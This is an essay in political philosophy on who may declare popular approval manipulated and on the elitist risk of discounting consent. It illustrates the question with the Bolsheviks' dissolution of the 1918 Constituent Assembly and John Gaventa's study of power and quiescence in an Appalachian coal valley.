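# Who may say that popular approval was manipulated? The elitist risk in discounting consent

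## What is claimed when approval is called manipulated

Governments, parties and companies often justify what they do by saying that people voted for it, told pollsters they liked it, or kept using it. A critic may reply that this popular approval does not count because someone manipulated the people who gave it. Political philosophers have long debated such replies under the headings of consent, legitimacy and ideology. Approval that a ruler has engineered looks like a poor justification for his rule. But whoever gets to decide which approval was engineered has a good deal of power too, because they can set aside what people say they want.

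Suppose a government wants a law that lets the police hold suspects for longer. Before it campaigns, 48 per cent of adults approve of the law, 30 per cent disapprove and 22 per cent have no view. The government then uses an AI system to write to every adult, tailoring each message to that person's known fears and habits. Afterwards, 60 per cent approve, 30 per cent disapprove and 10 per cent have no view. Ministers announce that the public supports them, but a critic replies that the 60 per cent does not count.

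### Approval and what can be wrong with it

Approval means speaking or voting in favour of a ruler, policy, project or product. Legitimacy is the standing that approval is supposed to confer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two uses of the word. Used descriptively, it refers to what people believe about those who rule them. The sociologist Max Weber used it this way, calling a regime legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. Used normatively, it refers to whether the rulers' power is justified. On Weber's usage, a critic who calls approval manipulated has little to complain of, since people do hold the belief. The complaint only makes sense on the normative usage. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, describes the gap between belief and justification as one between supporting something and having reason to support it.

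Approval can be flawed in several ways, and people who dispute it often confuse them. It may be insincere, as when people voice it out of fear or convenience while privately disagreeing. The economist Timur Kuran named this "preference falsification". Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his book's definition, which is choosing a public preference (the one conveyed to others) that differs from one's private preference (the one that would be expressed without social pressure). *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Those who come to dislike a government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak, so a seemingly unshakeable government can lose its support after a slight and almost accidental rise in the opposition's apparent size. His later paper on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never* (online edition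 2011), applies this to 1989. By suppressing their antipathy, people had made governments they despised look invincible, and had misled even themselves about the chances of a revolt.

Approval may also be uninformed. Perhaps many of the 60 per cent do not know that the detention law has no expiry date, and nobody has hidden this from them; they have not looked. Manipulated approval differs from both in that it is sincere but comes from influence that bypasses or misleads people's judgement.

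Insincere, uninformed and manipulated approval need different remedies. A secret ballot deals with insincere approval, and a clear leaflet may deal with uninformed approval. Neither is sure to correct manipulated approval, because a voter who has read the leaflet and votes in secret may still act on the fear that the campaign raised. A critic who says that people are falsifying their preferences claims to report what they already think. Saying that someone manipulated them is a much bolder claim about other adults, because it treats what they already think as defective.

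A charge of false consciousness is a bolder claim still. The term covers beliefs that subordinate people hold, that hide their own interests from them, and that help to keep them subordinate. It would explain why most exploited people do not strike, a puzzle that Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, takes from the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich. In the theory of ideology as Rosen reconstructs it, the ruled accept their rulers although nobody has set out to deceive them, because something in the structure of society produces the beliefs that sustain it. The charge is therefore harder to prove and harder to refute, since there need not be a manipulator or a campaign whose messages an investigator could read.

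### Four claims in one sentence

"The approval does not count, because they were manipulated" can mean up to four things:

1. A bad kind of influence produced the approval.
2. The approval therefore justifies nothing.
3. The people really want something else, or ought to.
4. The critic may act on that.

Each step down this list needs its own premise, and someone could accept any step and reject the next. People tend to go from the first claim to the last as if they were all one claim.

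To show that bad influence produced the approval, the critic needs evidence that the influence worked and a standard for calling it bad, and that standard is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that most accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and that all of them face counterexamples. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden leaves out nagging and peer pressure, while one that counts any non-rational influence includes dressing up for a job interview and possibly a graphic warning about smoking. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, conclude that no definition will work and that there is no clear boundary between manipulative and innocent influence. The government's messages are a disputed case. Every sentence in them might be true, and everyone might know who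 sent them, yet they might still work by making an unlikely danger feel close. Somebody has to decide whether that is manipulation, and reasonable people will disagree.

The fact that a campaign ran does not show that it produced the approval that followed. In the example, approval rose from 48 per cent before the campaign to 60 per cent after it, a net change of 12 points. That figure is only a rough guide to the campaign's effect, since people may have moved in both directions and some may have moved for reasons of their own. A critic who discounts all 60 points discards the opinions of many people whom the campaign may never have affected.

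Even if the messages did produce the majority, it is disputed whether the approval still justifies anything. Consent offers a strong analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent. Extending this to politics also requires a view about what approval contributes to legitimacy. Bernard Williams held that acceptance does not count if the power it is meant to justify produced it. Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene disagree, in the exchange that Rossi recounts, and argue that support which a power generates for itself still carries significant weight. Their position is somewhat plausible, because every lasting government shapes its citizens' values to some extent, at least through schools, and discounting all such support would leave few governments with any.

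Losing the approval also does not settle whether the government is legitimate. The accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legitimacy differ widely on how much approval matters. For Thomas Hobbes, a sovereign stays legitimate as long as he protects his subjects. For Joseph Raz, authority is justified if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgment would. John Locke is known for basing legitimacy on consent, but even for him consent is not sufficient, because a government that suspends natural law is illegitimate whatever people agreed to. On some readings of Locke, consent is not necessary either. A follower of Hobbes could therefore grant everything the critic says about the messages without doubting the government's legitimacy, but a democrat who thinks that laws get their authority from the people's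 will could not.

The argument most often goes wrong when it claims that people want something else, because discounting their approval does not show that they disapprove. If the critic discounts the whole 60 per cent, 30 per cent are still against the law, 10 per cent have no view, and the views of the other 60 per cent are unknown. If the critic discounts only the 12 points, the law loses its majority, but its supporters still outnumber its opponents by 48 to 30. Neither calculation shows that the public rejects the law. To claim that it does, the critic needs either separate evidence of what people would say under better conditions or a theory of what is good for them. A survey could support the claim that people really want shorter detention, but it could not show that they ought to want it.

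Rosen shows how easily a theory can take the place of evidence. A Marxist, he writes, can always argue that present societies are capitalist and hence oppressive, that their members accept them, and that those members must therefore suffer from false consciousness. Rosen finds this conclusion highly dubious, even if one grants that the societies are oppressive. People might accept an oppressive order because they see no better one within reach, because revolt is dangerous, or because they weigh things differently from the theorist. The argument doesn't rule out any of these explanations. Anyone who makes it starts by judging that people ought to object, then attributes their failure to do so to a fault in their minds.

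The last claim is that the critic may act. To discount approval is to deny that it justifies what someone says it justifies, whereas to override people is to act against what they say they want. Having grounds to discount people's approval does not entitle the critic to override them. If a surgeon tricks a patient into consenting to an operation, that surgeon may not operate, but the trick does not permit a second surgeon to perform a different operation that he thinks the patient needs. Ordinarily, someone should explain the matter honestly and ask the patient again.

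Acting for people's own good against their stated wishes is paternalism, which means interfering with their choices or substituting one's own judgement for theirs, for their benefit. Soft paternalism interferes less, stopping Mill's walker at the unsafe bridge only to check that he knows the danger. Even with gentle paternalism, it can be hard to know what people's interests are. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", which are small changes in how choices are presented, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They intend nudges to leave people better off by their own standards. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) reports Mark White's objection, which is about how the nudger can be sure what interests each person really has. One answer is that nudges are weak, so anyone who wants something else will resist them. A critic who repeals a law that 60 per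 cent support cannot give that answer, because a repeal binds everyone.

Discounting approval can also do harm. If the detention law may take effect only with public approval, a person who can declare that approval void can stop the law and any law that replaces it. That person has a veto, even without claiming to know what anyone really wants. A veto is a smaller power than overriding, but it still needs limits.

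### Two opposite errors

One error is to take all approval at face value. A ruler who controls what people hear can then manufacture his own justification by shaping opinion, measuring it, and citing the result. Noggle makes this point about democracies, where governing elites may be moulding the opinion from which they claim to derive their legitimacy. He also reports William Gorton's worry that journalists and fact-checkers lack the time to monitor all the messages tailored to small groups. In the example, every adult receives a different letter, so an opponent has no single text to answer. If only the final percentage matters, the government has a strong reason to campaign this way.

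The other error is to let people dismiss approval at will. Any minority can then rule in the people's name by treating each sign that the people disagree as further proof of how badly someone has misled them. Terence Ball, whom Noggle quotes, calls the charge that democracy is especially open to manipulation one of the "stock weapons" of aristocrats and other opponents of democracy. In an early example, Herodotus concluded that a crowd is easier to deceive than one man, because Aristagoras failed to talk the king of Sparta into helping the Ionians against Persia but then succeeded with the Athenians.

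Rulers can make the second error as well as the first, just as their critics can. A government can cite its own poll numbers while attributing its opponents' support to foreign agents. Accusing others of manipulation can also be a means of influence. Noggle notes that charges of "fake news" against mainstream media may drive viewers towards more partisan outlets, where manipulation is easier.

### Tests, judges and consequences

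Avoiding both errors requires a way to tell which approval to discount. Under a content test, approval is defective because of what people approve of, on the reasoning that nobody in their right mind could want such a law. Rossi objects to a similar approach, the kind of ideology critique (criticism of widely held beliefs for helping to keep a form of power in place) that treats beliefs as flawed when they contribute to injustice. He argues that using it to filter approval just means applying a moral standard to the regime itself, so what people think makes no difference to the verdict.

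A process test examines how approval came about, whatever its content. Rossi proposes a test of this kind, under which the belief that "father knows best" is unreliable if a patriarchal family instilled it, because the father has then been judge in his own case. A critic who adopts a process test must accept its results, even awkward ones. Rosen imagines a society that believes the earth goes round the sun because it identifies the sun with its ruler and the earth with his subjects. The belief is true, but they hold it for the wrong reasons. A process test can likewise void approval of an excellent law, and a critic who applies it only to laws he dislikes is in fact applying a content test.

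The counterfactual test is whether people would still approve without the suspect influence. The political theorist Robert Goodin built this into his definition of manipulation in 1980. As Noggle explains it, manipulation is deceptive and turns people away from their "putative will", the decision they would have made without it. The test cannot work alone, since good arguments also change what people would otherwise have decided. It needs a process test to identify the influence to remove, and a decision about what to put in its place. Perhaps 48 per cent would approve of the detention law if the letters were removed and nothing replaced them. If every household received an honest account of the law instead, the figure might be 35 or 65, and no one can know which without trying.

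Somebody has to apply whichever test is used. Rosen asks what entitles a theorist to think that he knows better than the people he studies. People often judge their own past thoughts and feelings to have been mistaken, so Rosen sees no reason in principle why one person may not judge another's, provided that he can justify the judgement. This seems to be a sound defence of saying that other people are mistaken, but it does not show that the person who says so should also decide what happens next, especially if he stands to gain from the finding.

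Anyone who calls approval manipulated must therefore say what test they are using, who applies it, and what should follow. Suppose a court finds that the government's letters misled people about the detention law, and orders a fresh vote after a plain account of what the law does. The court has discounted the 60 per cent approval but left the decision with the voters. A critic who takes office, decides that no sensible person could have wanted the law, and repeals it without asking anyone has discounted the same approval and taken the decision away from them.

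## The Bolsheviks and the dissolved Constituent Assembly of 1918

In January 1918 the Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that had seized power in Russia ten weeks earlier, shut down the country's first freely elected national assembly after a single sitting. Their leader, Vladimir Lenin, argued that the election, in which his party had come a distant second, had not expressed the will of the people.

### The election and the single sitting

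When the Tsar fell in early 1917, liberals and socialists alike wanted an elected Constituent Assembly to give Russia a constitution. The Provisional Government kept postponing the election. By the time voting began on 25 November, the Bolsheviks had overthrown that government in the October Revolution of 7 November (25 October in the calendar then used in Russia). According to *Soviets or Parliament?*, a Trotskyist account by the League for the Fifth International, Lenin wanted a further delay so that people could first feel the effects of the new government's decrees, but most of his party's leaders thought it was too late. Letting the vote go ahead also gave the Bolsheviks time, since many of their opponents thought the new government was just another temporary one, as Siegelbaum explains in *Constituent Assembly*.

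Women and men voted by secret ballot, and estimates of turnout run from 55 to 64 per cent. Historians' totals differ a little because the returns are incomplete, but historians agree on the order of the parties. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from the peasants, won about 38 per cent, and a separate Ukrainian party of the same name won about 13 per cent more. The Bolsheviks won about 23 per cent. They came first in Petrograd and Moscow and did well among the soldiers, but they had 183 seats to the Socialist Revolutionaries' 324. Lenin never disputed the defeat. He put his party's share at 25 per cent, using the returns for 54 constituencies (Lenin, 1919).

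Two days before the Assembly met, the new government's supporters adopted a declaration that all power belonged to the soviets, the councils elected by workers, soldiers and peasants (Presidential Library, *Decree on Constituent Assembly dissolution adopted*). On 18 January they asked the Assembly to endorse it. Lenin's *Declaration Of The R.S.D.L.P. (Bolsheviks) Group At The Constituent Assembly Meeting* (1918) claimed that the "vast majority of working Russia" demanded this. The Assembly refused. The Bolsheviks walked out, and late that night the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, their partners in government, followed them. The remaining deputies approved the armistice with Germany and its allies and passed a land law, until the soldiers and Red Guards around the building told them to stop. They had sat for about thirteen hours. Red Guards kept them out the next day, and the soviets' Central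 Executive Committee dissolved the Assembly, with two members voting against and five abstaining.

### Two complaints about the vote

Lenin (1917) had given his reasons three weeks earlier in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*. Its nineteen points mix two complaints that need different remedies.

One procedural complaint was that the party lists were out of date. Under proportional representation people vote for lists, so the result reflects their will only if the lists match the real divisions between parties. The Socialist Revolutionaries submitted joint lists before the October Revolution and then split over it. In his draft of the dissolution decree, Lenin (1918) wrote that their voters could not have chosen between the right wing, which opposed the revolution, and the left, which supported it. He also argued that opinion had changed since the election. Most people could not yet have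 understood the revolution when they voted, he claimed, and only afterwards could they watch the new government negotiate for peace.

The complaint about the lists was fair, though it is hard to say how much difference they made. By the figures Lenin used in 1919, the Bolsheviks had 9.0 million of 36.3 million votes and the Russian Socialist Revolutionaries had 16.5 million. The two governing parties would have reached a majority only if the left wing had won about 9.1 million of those 16.5 million votes, or 55 per cent. In the few places where the two wings ran separately, including Petrograd and Kazan, the left beat the right. But the left was already unusually strong in those two cities, so the results there are little evidence of how villages in Siberia or on the Volga would have voted, and it remains unclear whether the left would have won 55 per cent of the party's vote nationally.

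If Lenin was right, the voters were uninformed, had changed their minds, or had lacked the option they wanted, but none of this amounts to a charge of manipulation. The obvious remedy was another election. Lenin proposed one in the eighteenth thesis, but he required the Assembly both to accept new elections and to recognise without reservation Soviet power and its policies on peace, land and workers' control. Voters could then have picked new deputies, but they could not have decided the question in dispute, whether the soviets should rule. If the Assembly refused, Lenin wrote, the crisis could be settled "only in a revolutionary way".

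His other complaint was that a republic of soviets was a higher form of democracy than any republic with a parliament, and the only form that could secure the most painless transition to socialism. If that is true, neither redrawing the party lists nor waiting for news to reach the villages would have helped. Even an assembly elected the day before by the whole adult population would have ranked below the soviets.

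Lenin later argued in *The Proletarian Revolution and the Renegade Kautsky* that the soviets followed opinion more closely than the Assembly did. As evidence, he gave the Bolshevik share of delegates at five national soviet congresses: 13 per cent in June 1917, 51 per cent at the time of the October Revolution, 61 per cent in January 1918, 64 per cent in March and 66 per cent in July. The first three figures suggest that many workers and soldiers had swung towards his party. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because the congresses represented only those who took part in soviets. The July figure is weaker still, because three weeks earlier the Central Executive Committee had excluded the right and centre of the Socialist Revolutionaries and recommended that every soviet expel them too.

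### Consciousness from outside

The second complaint rested on a theory about what workers can learn by themselves. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin had argued that workers left to their own efforts reach only "trade-union consciousness", the conviction that they should form unions, strike and press for better labour laws. He thought they had to learn how the whole society works, and why they should replace it, from outside the economic struggle with their employers. He took the idea partly from Karl Kautsky, then the leading Marxist theorist in Germany, whom he quoted at length. Lenin allowed that workers could become theorists themselves, so this teaching could come from within the working class. Still, on this view, when most workers back a moderate party, their votes show how far socialist teaching has spread rather than what is good for them.

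The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács gave the idea a more exact form in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), which came too late to influence the dissolution but helps to explain it. *Reification of Consciousness* quotes a definition of a class's true consciousness as the thoughts and feelings its members would have if they fully understood their situation and the interests that arise from it. Lukács called this "imputed" consciousness and insisted that it is neither the sum nor the average of what the members actually think, so interviewing every worker in Russia might not reveal it.

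This is an extreme counterfactual test, because it removes every misunderstanding a class has about its place in society rather than one suspect influence. Nobody can run such a test, so someone has to work out in theory what the enlightened class would think, and Lukács gave the communist party that role. Looking back on the book in 1967, he wrote that he had turned Lenin's idea into something purely intellectual, and that on his account it would be a miracle if imputed consciousness ever became revolutionary practice.

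### Power first and a majority afterwards

Lenin made his fullest case in 1919, arguing that popular approval was normally manufactured in elections under capitalism. In his view, poverty and isolation kept the masses ignorant, and the propertied classes owned what he called a "gigantic apparatus of falsehood and deception". A workers' party that waited for a majority before changing those conditions might therefore wait for ever, because the conditions would keep producing majorities against it. He thought the party should take power first, change how people lived, and let them compare the new rulers with the old.

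Lenin wrote that the proletariat, the class of wage workers, could not win unless most of the population came over to its side. His main example was land. Within hours of taking power, the Bolsheviks abolished the landowners' estates in a decree whose wording they copied from lists of peasant demands printed in the Socialist Revolutionaries' newspaper. On this telling, the Bolsheviks gave the peasants what they had asked for and what the parties they voted for had not delivered. Lenin also treated the civil war as a kind of experiment. The regions where his party had polled worst went over to the White generals Kolchak and Denikin, lived under them, and then rose against them.

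Some of this is persuasive. People do learn from living under a government, and a vote held while one side controls the news is poor evidence of what voters would think if they heard both sides. Siegelbaum writes that the decrees on land and peace made the Assembly matter less to many workers and soldiers. When leading Socialist Revolutionaries set up a rival government on the Volga in the Assembly's name, it attracted little popular support.

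But Lenin's account of deceived voters fits the election of 1917 badly. The Bolsheviks were already in office when people voted. By his own count, the parties of the landowners and the bourgeoisie won only 13 per cent, while 62 per cent went to the Socialist Revolutionaries, the Mensheviks (the more moderate Russian Marxists) and similar parties. If the propertied classes had an enormous apparatus for winning votes, it won relatively few for their own parties. Lenin could reply that it worked indirectly, by making workers and peasants trust moderate socialists who would not break with the bourgeoisie. But the returns can't confirm that reply, which has to rest on the same theory that the voters' choices were supposed to support.

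The promised majority raises a further difficulty, since the Bolsheviks' own rule was going to produce it. Bernard Williams's objection to counting acceptance produced by the power it is supposed to justify applies to a soviet government as much as to a capitalist one. Lenin would say that land and experience had persuaded the peasants, whereas the bourgeoisie had used lies. That is a real difference, and a process test could detect it, but the test would have to cover the whole process, including what the new government did to opposition newspapers and parties. The peasants who turned against Kolchak had chosen between two armies, and they may have preferred the Red one without wanting its party to rule alone.

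### Objections from other socialists

The best-known warning came from Trotsky, who later defended the dissolution. In *Our Political Tasks* (1904), he attacked Lenin's plan for a centralised party of professional revolutionaries. He objected to a party that thinks on behalf of the working class and so takes its place, and he expected the same thing to happen inside the party. The party organisation would replace the party, the central committee would replace the organisation, and finally a dictator would replace the central committee. His remedy, as Tony Cliff recounts it, was a broad party under the workers' democratic control. Trotsky later disowned the pamphlet. Geras notes in *Classical Marxism and Proletarian Representation* that Trotsky called its criticism of Lenin immature and mistaken, but allowed that it fitted some party activists of the time.

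Trotsky's chain exposes a weakness in the idea of imputed consciousness. If a party may speak for a class because it sees the class's interests more clearly, a committee that sees them more clearly than the party may speak for the party. The definition sets no limit on this substitution. The events of 1918 support this criticism to some extent. In June the soviets' leadership moved against the Mensheviks and most of the Socialist Revolutionaries. In July, after the Left Socialist Revolutionaries revolted in Moscow, it drove out most of them as well. In January the Bolsheviks had said that voters had lost the chance to choose the Left Socialist Revolutionaries. Six months later those voters could hardly choose them in the soviets either. Kautsky concluded that year, in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat*, that the dictatorship of a class was becoming the dictatorship of one party within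 it. A revolt is a serious reason to act against those who take part, but Kautsky pointed out that the June measure named whole parties and no individual offences.

Kautsky's main argument used Lenin's procedural complaint against him. In early December 1917 the Central Executive Committee had approved the principle that voters could recall their deputies and that soviets could order new elections, even to the Constituent Assembly. In Defence of Marxism's *In Defence of October* reproduces the Bolshevik draft, under which these elections would follow the usual rules of proportional representation. So when Lenin found that the joint lists had distorted the result, his own side had already proposed a remedy. Kautsky thought Lenin was committed to using it wherever the Socialist Revolutionaries had won.

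Kautsky also accused Lenin of deciding that the soviets were superior only after losing the election. This was unfair. Lenin replied that he had publicly called them superior in April 1917, on the day he returned to Russia, and that his party had adopted the view later that month. But a narrower version of the criticism holds. The congress that put the Bolsheviks in office called their government provisional, pending the Constituent Assembly, and that government claimed the right to override the Assembly only once it knew who had won.

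Later in 1918 the French socialist Jean Longuet asked Maxim Litvinov, the Bolshevik representative in London, whether the government should hold new elections. Litvinov answered that the situation did not allow it, that soviets expressed the will of the masses more precisely, and that his party would certainly win. Kautsky asked why, in that case, the party gave up the enormous advantage of a free vote. He admitted that by then the civil war made an election difficult. That excuse was weaker in January, although fighting had already begun in the south.

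In *The Russian Revolution*, written in a German prison in 1918, the revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg found the Bolshevik account of the outdated candidate lists "quite convincing". She agreed that the Bolsheviks should not have entrusted the revolution to deputies who reflected the Russia of the previous summer. She wrote that they should therefore have annulled the election and called another without delay. Trotsky had instead treated the fault in this assembly as an argument against all of them, claiming that "the cumbersome mechanism of democratic institutions" cannot keep up with a revolution. Luxemburg called abolishing those institutions a remedy worse than the disease, because it suppressed the active political life through which people correct their institutions' faults.

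Luxemburg added that outside pressure can change deputies' views after they are elected. One of her examples was the English Long Parliament, which began by kneeling to the king and ended by abolishing the monarchy. The example is weaker than she made it sound, because the army had to expel the members who wanted to negotiate before the rest would put Charles I on trial. That looks more like Lenin's method than hers. Her case for a fresh election doesn't depend on this example, or on whether she continued to hold that view. Savran argues in *Rosa Luxemburg and the Russian Revolution* that she changed her mind on the decisive issues during the German revolution that began later that year.

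### Berlin on the "real" self

The socialist critics mostly accepted that a class can be wrong about its interests, and argued over what a party may do in response. Isaiah Berlin, who had witnessed the revolution in Petrograd as a boy, saw a danger in how people describe such errors. His lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguished negative liberty, or freedom from interference by others, from positive liberty, or being one's own master. Positive liberty is an attractive ideal, but he traced how it can turn into a defence of tyranny.

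A person may be free of other people's interference and still be a slave to passion or ignorance. It then seems natural to divide him into a higher self, which is rational and knows his true aims, and a lower self, which has the desires he actually feels. Next, someone identifies the higher self with something larger than the individual, such as a nation, a church or a class. Whoever speaks for that larger body can now force people to do what they refuse to do and call them free, on the grounds that their "real" selves have willed it. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". It equates what a man would choose if he were someone he is not, or not yet, with what he does choose.

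Lukács's definition, which describes what workers would think if they fully understood their situation, comes close to this. It is reasonable to ask what they would think. The impersonation starts when a party presents the answer as what the workers want now. Lenin's sixteenth thesis can be read that way, because he writes that the Assembly must clash with the "will and interests" of the exploited classes. Claims about will and claims about interests need different evidence, and a vote or a poll is direct evidence only of will.

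Berlin's argument does not refute every claim about hidden interests. Suppose the workers in a paint factory like their jobs and admire the owner, and none of them knows that the lead in the paint is poisoning them. They have an interest in leaving, or in safer paint, even before anyone tells them about the lead. A doctor who tells them is giving them information they can decide how to use, not putting a false self in place of the real one.

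Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he rejected the further claim that this isn't coercion. An honest paternalist has to admit that he is acting against people's wishes, then show that the benefit is large, that he is likely to be right, and that asking them would not be enough. The impersonator, who claims that people really want what he imposes, skips these steps because on his account nobody has refused anything.

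Parts of Lenin's case escape the objection because he was often candid about force. In the sixteenth thesis he also wrote that the interests of the revolution stand higher than the formal rights of the Assembly, openly claiming a right to override an elected body. This claim relies on a content test because it makes the worth of the revolution decisive, and it would apply equally to an assembly with faultless lists and well-informed voters. Anyone who accepts it need not show that the 1917 election misrepresented anyone. The argument about lists can't justify the override to people who doubt that the revolution was worth it, because that argument supports only a new election.

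Charles Taylor, a philosopher who defended positive liberty against Berlin's heirs, argued in 1979 that people can be mistaken about their own deepest purposes and so are not the final authority on whether they are free. He denied that this makes any official body the authority instead, because people differ too much for any one doctrine to correct them all. The same objection applies to the case for the dissolution. Even if Russian workers and peasants had misread their interests, it would not follow that the Bolsheviks had read them correctly. The Mensheviks and both wings of the Socialist Revolutionaries also claimed to know those interests, and voters had just been asked to choose among the parties.

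## A scholar's judgement of consent in an Appalachian coal valley

A scholar who thinks a community does not really accept its rulers claims, like Lenin, to know something about people's minds that they have not told him. Lenin could send soldiers to close an assembly whose majority he thought mistaken, while the scholar can only write about what he thinks. In the 1960s, American political scientists argued about whether evidence could ever support such a claim. John Gaventa later tried to supply that evidence from a coal valley on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

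### Polsby's objection and Lukes's answer

Nelson Polsby had worked with Robert Dahl on a study of New Haven, Connecticut, which looked for power in who got their way in open disputes over schools, redevelopment and party nominations. Other scholars objected that an upper class might dominate a town so thoroughly that nobody disputed anything. In *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), Polsby argued that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him, so that nothing they say counts against him. He also pointed out that countless things fail to happen in any town. He thought a researcher could reasonably ask why residents had not got something that many of them wanted, but not why they had failed to demand something that only the researcher thought they should want.

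Steven Lukes answered Dahl and Polsby in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He agreed that one side exercises power when it wins an open dispute. Power can also keep an issue off the agenda, as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had argued, so that people have a complaint but nowhere to take it. Lukes added that power can shape what people want and what they think possible, so that they never form the complaint. Researchers using Dahl and Polsby's method would record a place where this had happened as contented.

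Lukes tried not to assign interests from outside. He wrote that the people concerned should identify their own interests, by what they would choose if they were relatively free of the other party's power. This test is counterfactual, though much milder than Lukács's. Researchers can sometimes apply it by watching what people do in "abnormal times", when their rulers' power weakens, or by comparing two similar places.

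Lukes's example of a comparison was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not do so until 1962. Lukes thought it fair to assume that people in Gary would rather not be poisoned. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out that they might have feared losing their jobs more than they feared the pollution. The comparison helps because people in East Chicago also depended on steel.

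### The valley and its landowner

Gaventa, who had been a student of Lukes's at Oxford, applied the ideas of Bachrach and Lukes to the Clear Fork Valley in central Appalachia in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). He wanted to know why people living with glaring inequality stayed quiet, and when they would begin to rebel. Gaventa (2018) later summed up his answer in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited*. Over several generations, corporate control of land and minerals had built up a system of power that kept some issues and voices out of politics. At the extreme, it led people to accept and even defend an unjust order.

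He had described the valley in *In Appalachia*, a polemical article published in the magazine Southern Exposure in 1973. One company, the American Association of London, owned about 85 per cent of the land, or 50,000 acres. Other firms leased it, mined more than 2.2 million tons of coal a year, and paid the Association between 20 cents and a dollar a ton. Thirty per cent of the valley's workforce was unemployed. In Claiborne County, on the Tennessee side, the Association owned 17 per cent of the land surface and perhaps 90 per cent of the coal, but its property provided only 3 per cent of local revenue in 1970. Assessors valued large tracts of untouched coal at $25 an acre, less than the cheapest farmland in the county.

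The Association had arrived in the late 1880s. It used British money to build the town of Middlesboro and acquired about 80,000 acres around it. Some families sold their land for fifty cents or a dollar an acre, without knowing or caring what the coal underneath was worth. Residents told Gaventa that the company's agents had got other families out by fraud, by having a man jailed and offering bail in return for his land, or by burning down the house.

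There were also signs of approval. In 1891 the local newspaper reported that townspeople had held a three-hour mass meeting in the opera hall to thank the company's officers. A 1905 book about the coalfield and its creators described the Association's mountain tenants as true friends who helped to protect its property. Neither is good evidence of what the tenants thought, because the people at the meeting were probably those who had done well out of the boom, and the tenants did not write the book.

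By the time Gaventa arrived, the valley's people had lost most of their work. The county had 1,230 coal-mining jobs in 1952 and 282 in 1958. Many of the remaining jobs were in strip-mining, which uses bulldozers and dynamite to remove the side or top of a mountain and needs few workers. Lewis Lowe, who had spent 46 years in the mines, told Gaventa that the company had evicted him twice to make way for strip-mining. Once, in the middle of winter, it gave him, his wife and their six children three days to leave. The company's local manager said openly that everyone would be better off if people left its land.

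### How Gaventa tested the silence

Gaventa looked for both kinds of evidence that Lukes had suggested. One kind was how people acted when those with power over them lost some of it. In the crash of 1893, the Association lost its town but kept almost all its control of the mountains, so the crash was a poor early test. A court auctioned the Association's 80,000 acres the next year, and essentially the same shareholders bought them back for $25,000.

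A better test came in the Depression, and Gaventa gave a chapter to the protests of 1929 to 1933. Miners in the area struck when work was scarce, and some joined a Communist-led union before the coal operators, the local authorities and hunger defeated them. But they were fighting the operators who employed them, not the London company that owned the land. According to Southern Exposure, residents first challenged the Association itself in the early 1970s. They complained about its taxes and asked it for land for houses and industry, and got some after years of refusals. About 200 people in Tennessee's five main coal counties also formed a group called Save Our Cumberland Mountains to fight strip-mining and tax evasion.

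Gaventa used the miners' union for a comparison. In 1969 the reformer Joseph Yablonski ran against its president, Tony Boyle, whom critics accused of corruption and of neglecting safety. Boyle won, and three weeks later gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. Officials of the union's District 19, which had its office in Middlesboro, had helped arrange the killing. Gaventa asked why reform gained less ground in this district than in other coalfields, where men did the same work and voted on the same ballot. The comparison is a good one, but it is evidence of fear at least as much as of belief, because miners in District 19 had better reason than most to keep quiet about which candidate they preferred.

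His method can be set out as five steps, and the scholar's values affect each of them to some degree.

1. Choose an inequality that people could be expected to resent. Gaventa chose land, taxes and jobs. A miner might care more about his church, or about being left alone, than about who owns the mountain.
2. Show that people did not challenge it. The scholar has to decide what counts as a challenge. Strikes and petitions leave records, whereas grumbling and stolen timber mostly don't.
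3. Trace what the powerful did to keep people quiet. This depends least on values, because evictions and tax assessments are matters of fact. Even so, someone has to decide whether ordinary acts such as offering a man a job are exercises of power.
4. Observe similar people under weaker control, or the same people once control has weakened. The scholar decides which places are similar, and whether newcomers have removed an influence or brought in one of their own.
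5. Conclude that the earlier silence was not agreement. The temptation here is to add that people must have wanted what the scholar would have wanted in their place.

The fourth step was awkward for Gaventa because he was one of the newcomers. In 1971 he and two colleagues wrote a study of coal taxes for a student health project, and he prepared the report on property taxes that Save Our Cumberland Mountains submitted to a Senate subcommittee. Gaventa later wrote that the area's first two large community groups grew out of activist research into who owned the land. A follower of Polsby could say that activists produced the rebellion in the same way that the company had produced the calm.

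A reasonable reply is that residents could check what the researchers told them about taxes against county records, and would not lose their homes if they ignored it. A process test would therefore treat the researchers' influence differently from the company's. But the residents had help when they rebelled, so the rebellion doesn't show what they would have done if the company's power had weakened and nobody had come to help them. This makes it a less exact match for Lukes's test.

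Some findings would have counted against Gaventa. If residents had seen the tax figures, had had other homes and jobs to go to, and had still defended the company in private and in a secret ballot, that would have been strong evidence of real consent. So would finding that people put up with the same taxes and strip-mining in valleys where hundreds of small owners shared the land, because the silence in Clear Fork would then have needed some explanation other than the landlord.

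A determined scholar could still avoid refutation by saying that residents had absorbed the company's outlook so deeply that it outlasted the company's power. This may sometimes be true, because habits of deference can survive the conditions that created them. But unless he says beforehand how long the effect should last and what would show that it had worn off, Polsby's objection applies in full.

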